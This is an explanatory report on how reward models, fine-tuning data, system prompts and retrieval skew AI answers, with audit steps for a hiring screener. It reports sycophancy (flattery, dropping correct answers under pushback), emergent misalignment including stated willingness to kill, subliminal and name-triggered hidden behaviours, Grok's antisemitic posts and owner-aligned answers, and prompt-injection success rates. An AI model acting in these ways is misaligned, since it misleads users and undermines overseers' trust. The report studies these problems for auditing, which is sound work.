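Attempts to remove a preference for long answers can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model, DeBERTa, did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did worse with long correct answers, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

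The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested still favoured longer responses. Both results can be right, because most of the newer models come from a later generation and maths problems differ from general questions. A developer who downloads a reward model therefore cannot assume that it favours longer responses or that it favours shorter ones.

All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A screening tool trained with such a reward model could learn to present an uncertain assessment as a firm one.

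Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. Inside a reward model, a list of numbers h represents each answer. The researchers averaged h over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction of length, p, scaled to a length of 1. They then removed that direction before the model computed its reward:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far the answer lies along p. The method reduced the biases about length and doubt and, in some models, a bias about the position of an answer. The length correction lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

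Removing a direction did not work for sycophancy. On questions that a reward model could otherwise answer, a wrong suggestion from the user led it to prefer the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement reduced these errors but also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. This supports Bhattacharjee and colleagues' objection that agreement is often appropriate, and means that a correction has to account for whether the user is right.

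### What the starting model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further, and the reward model keeps some of the original's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and computed the reward for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. They then compared the rewards for two lists of words from psychology, one about agency (such as freedom and success) and one about communion (such as love and family).

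The ten answers that the Gemma-based reward models scored highest included, on average, five words about communion and none about agency. For the Llama-based reward models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. However, the reward models differed in their training data as well as their base models.

To isolate the effect of the starting model, the researchers trained their own reward models from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. They used the same 77,000 preference pairs and training settings for both. The difference in values between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed for about the first third, and then stopped narrowing.

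With a second collection, the researchers varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. They needed roughly 100,000 to largely offset the difference between Gemma and Llama. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A company with a few thousand ratings from recruiters would have far too few to count on the same effect.

The theory of preference optimisation offers a way to compare the starting models directly. Its solution, in which each new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β), rearranges to

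r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

Any two models can be used as π and π₀, as if one had been trained from the other. Christian and colleagues used Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the trained one. They weighted the logarithm by the two models' average probability for each word, because very unlikely words would otherwise dominate. "Freedom" then had the highest implied reward and "Love" nearly the lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

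The difference therefore also appears in larger models, although the training experiments used only small ones. Its practical effect is less clear, because the study mostly measured one-word answers to very general questions. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love", for example, might not visibly change an assessment of a warehouse worker.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested values more concretely by having seven open reward models score the options in American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores to percentages by weighting each option by exp(reward), then compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. On tests of stereotypes, however, each model behaved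 differently.

Describing the target group in the prompt barely changed how closely a reward model's opinions matched that group's, and made the match worse more often than better. A developer is therefore unlikely to correct a reward model's opinions by adding a sentence about whose views it should represent.

The percentages depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Scores of 1 and 0 for two options become 73% and 27%, while scores of 5 and 0 become 99% and 1%. A reward model with small scores will therefore produce percentages like those of a population with mixed opinions, and will seem closest to groups whose answers are evenly spread. That could account for part of the common ranking. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

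### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Sycophancy is usually blamed on human feedback. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of open models from five families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions came from successive stages: pretraining (initial training on a large body of text), supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and release. Each version answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B".

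Counting changed answers would have been misleading, because a model can resist a claim simply by being more certain. The researchers therefore measured the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one:

lead = ln(P(own answer) / P(suggested answer))

The push is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a pretrained model has a lead of 1 and a claim pushes it by 1.5. The model switches. After further training, its lead is 5 and the same claim pushes it by 3. The push has doubled, but the model keeps its answer because the lead is larger.

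Pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared how pretrained and released models ranked pairs of claims and found the same order in 196 of 200 comparisons. Later training increased the models' confidence in their answers and, in three of the five families, increased the influence of credible sources.

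A second test, in which the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after a correct answer, gave a different result. The three pretrained models that the researchers could test this way mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its pretrained version. Even on the 20% of questions they had answered most confidently, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of correct answers.

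Models gave in to such pushback right after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimisation. Preference optimisation then made this less common in the Tülu 3 family and more common in the OLMo 2 family.

Preference data therefore cannot be the only cause of sycophancy. An auditor who checked only recruiters' choices between draft assessments would miss the conversations used for supervised fine-tuning, which may show an assistant apologising and correcting itself whenever a user objects. Yao and colleagues did not test which examples were responsible. Their results are compatible with the theory by Shapira and colleagues, which predicts a change from the starting model's rate of sycophancy but allows that rate to rise or fall. Yao and colleagues studied small models that chose a letter without reasoning first, so their findings may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

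### Narrow data with broad effects

Supervised fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from those in the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, some of which expressed a willingness to kill people. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise from secure code, or from insecure code that the data presented as educational, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered as well as its quality.

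Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that the answers in the training data cause emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets chosen because they induce it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no emergent misalignment. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so a developer who checks only that rate may miss a problem that matters to them. Researchers still disagree about why bad answers have this effect. One proposal is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already present in the model.

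The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a separate study of open models in which the rate of misalignment was well under 1%. The measured rate also depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study reported misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

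The models that became misaligned did so late in training. On average, they had learned 93% of the coding task before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect a difference from models trained on secure code. Stopping training earlier may therefore prevent most of the harm, although an undetected difference could still exist.

These datasets are extreme because nearly every answer in them is bad. Recruiters' ratings that are too harsh towards some applicants are a much milder fault, and none of these experiments shows that such ratings would make a screening tool dangerous in general. However, the experiments are a reason to test a fine-tuned model on subjects that its training data does not cover.

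### Traits carried by unrelated data

Developers often use one model, the teacher, to write training answers for another, the student. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in small open models. A system prompt told the teacher to love a certain animal, actor or politician, and the teacher then continued lists of random numbers. Software discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list. The researchers fine-tuned a student, which started as a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the lists.

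One student model based on Qwen 2.5 named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher model's number lists. Such preferences were barely detectable in the lists themselves. A classifier trained to tell the lists of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones scored 0.53 on a measure where chance is 0.50.

The effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model. Some of the Qwen students even became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says in its summary of earlier work that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

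The training method may matter as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Later experiments also produced the effect when training changed all the weights of a Gemma model, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued.

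A company could run into this problem if it used a customised model to write training data for a fresh copy. The developers could not detect an inherited preference by reading the data, so they would need to know which teacher wrote it and under what system prompt. However, the teachers in these experiments had instructions to think about their favourite all the time, and a milder preference might not pass on at all.

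### When clean data strengthens an effect

In those later experiments, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmless-looking batch of data can become harmful once developers mix it with clean data. In one test, a teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for users named Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

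The same number of training steps on the original 5,000 lists still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change. Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists provide a contrast. In the first batch, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so training links German to the task, which ordinary conversations do not contain. The clean lists have the task without the German, so the name becomes the better explanation for the German.

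They put this into a simple regression model. Let n_p be the number of examples from the biased teacher, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the others, from 0 to 1. The share of the trait that appears in conversations mentioning the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The constants a and c reflect training's tendency to keep a model close to where it started. This works like adding a imaginary examples of the task alone and c of the name alone, none of them in German. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives these results:

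| Training data | Share of the trait |
|---|---|
| 5,000 biased lists | 3% |
| The same, with 100,000 closely matching clean lists | 76% |
| The same, with 100,000 unrelated examples | 3% |

The researchers chose the constants to show the shape of the effect, so the small gap between 76% and the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula. The last row does agree with an experiment in which the German disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean lists.

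The effect also occurred without a teacher model. When the researchers trained Qwen on outdated bird names, always with "Michael" in the prompt, it answered like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of tests that mentioned Michael. Adding examples that paired current bird names with other users' names raised the rate to 71.9%. In a test of misalignment, the rate rose less, from 6.7% to 15.7%, under a system prompt that had accompanied the bad examples. Under a normal system prompt, it was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

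Clean data do not always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on subliminal learning in which making a quarter of the data clean almost eliminated the trait. Apart from a small image classifier, their own experiments used purpose-built data and two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Ordinary feedback could still have a similar structure. Suppose recruiters at one depot reject almost everyone, and every record from that depot includes its name. A model trained only on those records would probably be harsh in every assessment, which a tester would notice. If the model were trained on records from every depot, it might be harsh only when an application names the harsh depot, and a test set without that name would miss the problem.

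## Reports from deployed systems

Companies usually change several things at once when they update a product, so it is harder than in an experiment to find out which change skewed the answers. The public cases also can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because most became known only after users complained. But they show that skewed answers do reach real users, and the most detailed accounts explain how the skews got through testing.

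### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

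OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals together, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, as public preference datasets also suggest.

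An extra signal can change which answer scores higher overall, even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.5 lower on users' ratings. If the main signal has three quarters of the weight, the plain answer leads by 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.10, and training can turn this small lead into a large change in behaviour.

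OpenAI had tested the update in three ways. Offline tests, which use prepared sets of questions, generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare it with the old one, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

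The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this problem because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to earn. If flattery raised those ratings, a more flattering model would score better in the tests.

The update as a whole clearly caused the change, since the earlier version gave more balanced answers, but it is much less certain which part was responsible. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and OpenAI said that each change "may have played a part". Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI did not report removing them one at a time from the finished update. It also described its assessment as early. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had given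 only one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to expert testers. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if A/B tests looked good. It would give some models to volunteers first, and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using people's feedback.

### The goblins

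A year later, OpenAI traced a less serious skew much more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The first clue came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

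The system prompt could have caused some of this, so OpenAI also examined the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks developers then spread the habit further by reusing model outputs for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never released with the Nerdy personality, mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

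OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to that model's prompt in Codex. The effects of a skewed reward can therefore outlast the feature that developers created it for.

The evidence for a cause is stronger here than for GPT-4o, because the users' conversations, the reward scores and the training records all point to the same reward. But OpenAI did not report retraining a model without that reward, so its exact share of the effect is unknown. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count. If a reward made the screening tool slightly harsher towards some applicants, counting a single word would not reveal it.

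### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had added it without asking for approval (Fortune, 2025). The cause is well established because users could read the instruction and xAI confirmed the change.

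After another change, on May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck, who got a similar reply to a photo from a dog show, argued that someone had written the response into the system, because chatbots' answers usually vary and Grok's kept making nearly identical points.

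This supports xAI's explanation, but the company described the change only in general terms in the statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and prevent employees from changing them without review. It also announced a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, as Kachwala (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*.

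Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. The NPR report *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) linked these posts to a prompt change the previous weekend. The new prompt encouraged "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on July 8, the day the posts drew wide attention.

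xAI later gave a different explanation in a statement that the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a software update accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran tests to find out which lines had caused the trouble, and blamed three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people. Another asked it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. CNN's report, by Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, quotes the same three lines.

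According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech. The earlier posts were part of the model's input, much like few-shot examples, but strangers had written them. In the screening tool, an instruction to match an applicant's tone could cause a milder version of this problem if rude applicants received ruder assessments.

xAI's tests were a sensible way to look for the cause, but its statement gave no results beyond the three lines. It also did not mention the instruction from the weekend, which was in the prompt for at least part of the same period. The two sets of instructions may have worked together. The programmer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published. Publishing prompts is of limited use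 to outside auditors if the live system can add other text.

The New York Times tested how xAI's prompt changes affected Grok's political answers. Its reporters gave Grok system prompts from different dates and asked it 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

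The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok's answer to a question about political violence since 2016 changed with its prompt. With a prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent. With one from July 6, it named the left, although NPR reported that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier. A business version without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers to a set of 41 questions.

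This is the best evidence that instructions skewed Grok, because the reporters asked the same questions with different prompts. It doesn't isolate the effect of any one line, since xAI often changed several together. Answers moved in both directions, which suggests that developers can't count on a general instruction to shift every answer the same way.

### Cases that involve search

There appears to be no well-documented public case, from 2026 or earlier, in which someone traced a product's skew to the contents of its retrieval index. The closest cases involve systems that search the web.

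When users asked Grok 4 for its surname in July 2025, it searched the web, found a meme about an earlier incident and answered "MechaHitler". On controversial subjects, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* quotes xAI as saying the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and tried to align itself with the company. This is plausible, but it is xAI's own interpretation of the model's reasoning. xAI then instructed the model, in its system prompt, not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

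In a case from September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, examined 168 answers about American elections from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. These figures describe the chatbots' sources and don't measure whether the answers themselves favoured a party. The cause is unclear, and could be the way the systems rank sources or a shortage of other coverage of local races.

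The other case is America.gov, a chatbot that the US government launched on September 29. That day, it answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing official findings that contradicted President Trump. The next day, it responded to the same question by saying that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". It still used official statistics to contradict Trump's claim about inflation. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The wording of the refusal suggests a new rule more than a missing document, but a separate filter could produce the same reply.

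The lack of cases involving an index is weak evidence that indexes are safer than prompts or feedback, because a document missing from an index rarely leaves an obvious sign in the answers. By contrast, users noticed Grok's odd replies immediately and could sometimes read the instructions behind them.

### Prompts in open-source software

To estimate how common a problem is, researchers need to examine systems that nobody has complained about. Rzig, Paul and colleagues, in *Developer Prompts in Practice* (2025), did this for prompts in the code of open-source programs. They started with 61,448 prompts from 20,598 projects, removed very short and non-English ones, and sampled 2,320 of the remaining 40,573.

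GPT-4o flagged 3.46% of the prompts as biased or likely to produce biased answers. One was a request to summarize "his career path" from any person's LinkedIn profile. Another described "a friendly secretary named KC", and the model's response gave KC hobbies stereotypically associated with women.

The researchers tested the detector on existing collections of labelled texts. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of biased texts it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

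| Type of bias | Prompts flagged | Detector's F1 score | Flagged prompts fixed by rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.03% | 0.93 | 82.8% |
| Race | 0.75% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Sexuality | 0.09% | 0.13 | 50% |

Only the gender figures come from a reliable detector. The rate for sexuality represents about two prompts, so the 50% success rate probably means rewriting fixed one of them.

To fix a prompt, GPT-4o wrote five new versions and checked them with the same detector, repeating the process up to ten times. This removed the flagged bias in 68.29% of cases. But with so many attempts, some versions may have passed by chance, and the detector could miss the same kinds of bias in a rewrite as in the original. Changing "his" to "their" in the LinkedIn prompt is a clear improvement. Confirming most of the other fixes would require separately testing the answers the prompts produce.

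Security problems were more common. In a prompt injection attack, someone enters text that makes the model ignore the developer's instructions. At least one of 42 known attacks worked on 10.75% of the prompts, and rewriting protected 41.81% of those. The researchers also tried to improve the performance of 100 prompts for open-ended questions, assuming that any prompt could be better. GPT-4o improved 37.1% of them by its own scoring, but some rewritten prompts did worse on new test inputs.

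These rates come from a sample that underrepresents prompts with no placeholder for outside text. Such prompts made up about half of the 40,573 in the collection but only about a sixth of the sample. An attacker has nowhere to insert text in them, so the injection rate across the whole collection is probably lower than 10.75%.

The bias rate may understate skew, because the detector mainly checked for biased language and stereotypes. The screening tool's prompt might easily pass this check, since each of its eight past decisions could be politely worded even though the skew was in who received invitations.

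## How to audit prompts and retrieval indexes

Some skews are not visible in the wording of a prompt or document. To find them, a team has to run the system many times, changing one thing at a time, and compare the answers. A small team can do this with a few hundred past cases, a list of real questions and access to its own prompt and index.

### Seven steps for a prompt

The screening tool's developers could begin with 1,000 past applications that the recruiters have already judged.

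1. Write down the reference before looking at any results. For the screening tool, it might be the recruiters' invitation rate on the same applications, plus a rule that the place of training should make no difference. A team that waits can choose whichever reference the tool happens to meet. No later step will reveal that the reference itself is unfair. If the recruiters were prejudiced, a tool that copies them will pass.
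2. Count the examples by group and outcome together. The count takes a minute and reveals that the eight examples include no invited applicant who trained abroad. It does not show how strongly the model reacts, and it misses details that nobody thought to count, such as gaps in employment.
3. Run the applications without the examples. The difference from the normal run is the effect of the examples. Any skew that remains comes from the model or the rest of the prompt.
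4. Shuffle the examples, then swap them for other sets. Li and colleagues, in their comparison of order and selection, gave every set the same default order (by label, then alphabetically) so that they could vary one thing at a time. Ten orders and ten sets, each tested on 250 applications, come to 5,000 runs. The developers should record the invitation rate for each group as well as accuracy.
5. Submit a blank application with "N/A" in every field, the measurement behind contextual calibration. This is a cheap check to repeat after every edit to the prompt, but a lean on a blank form may not carry over to real ones.
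6. Change a name or demographic detail in real applications and leave the rest alone. This catches direct reactions to that detail. It misses indirect clues, such as a school or a postcode, and it misses the tone of the written assessments unless someone scores them.
7. Use applications in the proportions that the company receives, because balanced test data can hide a gap in invitation rates. A second, balanced sample helps with groups that are rare among applicants.

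Steps 3 and 4 might produce these invented results:

| Run | Invited |
|---|---|
| Recruiters' decisions (the reference) | 50% |
| Tool without examples | 44% |
| Tool with its eight examples | 25% |
| The same examples in ten other orders | 22% to 31% |
| Ten other sets, each with two invitations and two rejections per group | 41% to 48% |

Here the model invites slightly too few people even without examples, and the examples lower the rate by another 19 points. Balanced sets bring the rate close to 50%, but no reordering of the original examples does, so the developers should replace them.

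A problem of this size could be easy to miss if engineers check only overall accuracy. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) propose comparing a model's accuracy across labels. They divide the standard deviation of those accuracies by the overall accuracy, so a model that does equally well on every label scores 0. In the earlier calculation where the examples cut the tool's invitation rate to 27%, its overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 65%. But it classified 88% of unsuitable applicants correctly and only 42% of suitable ones, which gives a score of 0.23/0.65 = 0.35.

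The Llama 2 models in that study scored about 0.4 with eight examples, averaged over 279 tasks. Contextual calibration made the skew worse in the instruction-tuned versions. These models are old, but the result is a reason to use the blank application as a warning and to test any correction based on it.

### Comparing a swap with a harmless edit

If a recommendation changes after a name swap, the name may not be the reason, because almost any edit changes some answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%.

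The recommended control is to have a language model reword each text without changing its meaning, altering about the same share of tokens as the swap did. The shares should match because larger edits change more answers. When the rewording grew from 5% to 60% of the tokens, a small Llama model changed 14% of its answers on whether patients could manage at home, up from 6%. Repeating the unchanged prompt is too weak a control because it measures only the model's ordinary variation between runs. In one reanalysis, 14 of 24 effects exceeded that variation, but 12 of those 14 were not significantly larger than the effect of rewording.

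*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on decisions in ten fields, including hiring and lending. Swapping names or other demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions, while trivial edits to punctuation or a single word changed roughly 5%. Swapping signs of prestige, such as the institution behind a credential, changed 5.8% of decisions overall and 10.9% in hiring. A screening tool may therefore react more to where applicants trained than to their names.

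However, these rates don't measure which group the changes favor. If all the changes in that 2.2% went against one group, they would create a gap of 2.2 points, as large as some gaps that Gao, Jiang and Yan found in newer models. The changes from a harmless edit, by contrast, may cancel out. So if a swap changes no more answers than rewording does, that is weak evidence that a tool is fair.

Yang and colleagues also measured the direction of gender's effect by giving Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses and asking which job each person had. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a highly significant effect. A shift of that size would turn a 50% probability into 38%, though the model was usually too certain for it to change the answer. This measure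 requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Auditors without them can still count how many answers change in each direction.

### How precise the results are

Suppose the developers change the place of training from home to abroad in 1,000 applications, and 50 recommendations change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, where p is the rate and n the number of cases:

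1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000) ≈ 0.014

The flip rate is therefore 5%, give or take 1.4 points. The next step is to split the changes by direction and compare them with a control (the numbers are again invented):

| Edit to 1,000 applications | Invite to reject | Reject to invite | Flip rate | Net change in invitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | 40 | 10 | 5.0% | −3.0 ± 1.4 points |
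| Rewording of the same size | 24 | 21 | 4.5% | −0.3 ± 1.3 points |

The two edits change almost the same number of recommendations, but only the first clearly lowers the invitation rate. The rows differ by 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points if their errors are independent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The margins for the net change come from the paired version of the formula, 1.96 × √((f − d²)/n), where f is the flip rate and d the net change. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the tool invited 25% of people before the edit and 22% after it, treating these as two separate groups of applicants would give a margin of 3.7 points, and the developers would dismiss a real drop of 3 points as noise.

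The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs came from 100 applications with ten names each, and all ten versions always changed together, the margin on the flip rate would be 4.3 points. Miller recommends calculating the error by cluster when pairs are related, and found that doing so tripled the error on one reading test. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because that can change the behaviour being tested. Running each case several times at the normal temperature is safer.

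The formula fails when there are few cases. If none of 50 recommendations changes, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases. For 0 changes in 50 pairs, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%.

Small tests also miss real effects. Suppose harmless edits change 5% of recommendations and name swaps change 10%. With 50 pairs, an exact binomial test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the difference only 38% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 180 pairs.

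Free software can handle most of this. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that computes paired tests and confidence intervals from a table of individual results. The library can also correct for multiple comparisons, which matters because a team that tests 20 harmless details should expect about one to look significant by chance.

If a swap reveals a skew, Basu and Chakraborty suggest using the model only to extract facts, such as years of experience, and having a fixed rule make the decision. With this design, none of the hiring decisions they tested changed after a swap. But across all fields, the share of GPT-5.2's decisions that flipped rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted facts inconsistently. A fixed rule can also be unfair, so the developers would have to repeat the audit.

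### Five steps for an index

1. List every source by origin, date, language and viewpoint, and next to it list the known sources that the team left out. For the screening tool, the first list contains the handbook and the job descriptions, and the second contains the staff committee's minutes. This step catches omissions, which search tests easily miss. Viewpoint is a matter of judgement, so two people should label a sample separately and compare their labels.
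2. Record what the software removed during cleaning, splitting and filtering, file by file. If 99% of the handbook's main text reached the index but only 70% of its annexes did, a filter for short chunks may be responsible. Someone also has to read a sample of the deleted text, because the percentages do not reveal whether it was a page number or an exception to a rule.
3. Measure how often each chunk appears in the results for a large set of questions. This finds chunks that are in the index but rarely reach the language model. It does not show what the model does with the chunks it receives.
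4. Add a demographic cue to the questions and check whether the documents or answers change. This catches unequal treatment of users, but only for the cues that the team tries.
5. When a skew appears, replace one part of the system at a time to find the cause.

### Measuring retrievability

A document's retrievability is the share of questions for which it appears in the top k results. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, summarises how unequal these shares are across the documents in an index.

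Take an index of five documents and ten questions, with one result per question. The documents appear 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 times. To calculate the coefficient, sort the counts from lowest to highest, multiply each by its position and add the results:

1 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 5 × 6 = 45

Then, with five documents and a total count of ten,

G = (2 × 45)/(5 × 10) − (5 + 1)/5 = 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6

If every document appeared equally often, G would be 0. If one document filled every place, G would be 0.8, the maximum for five documents.

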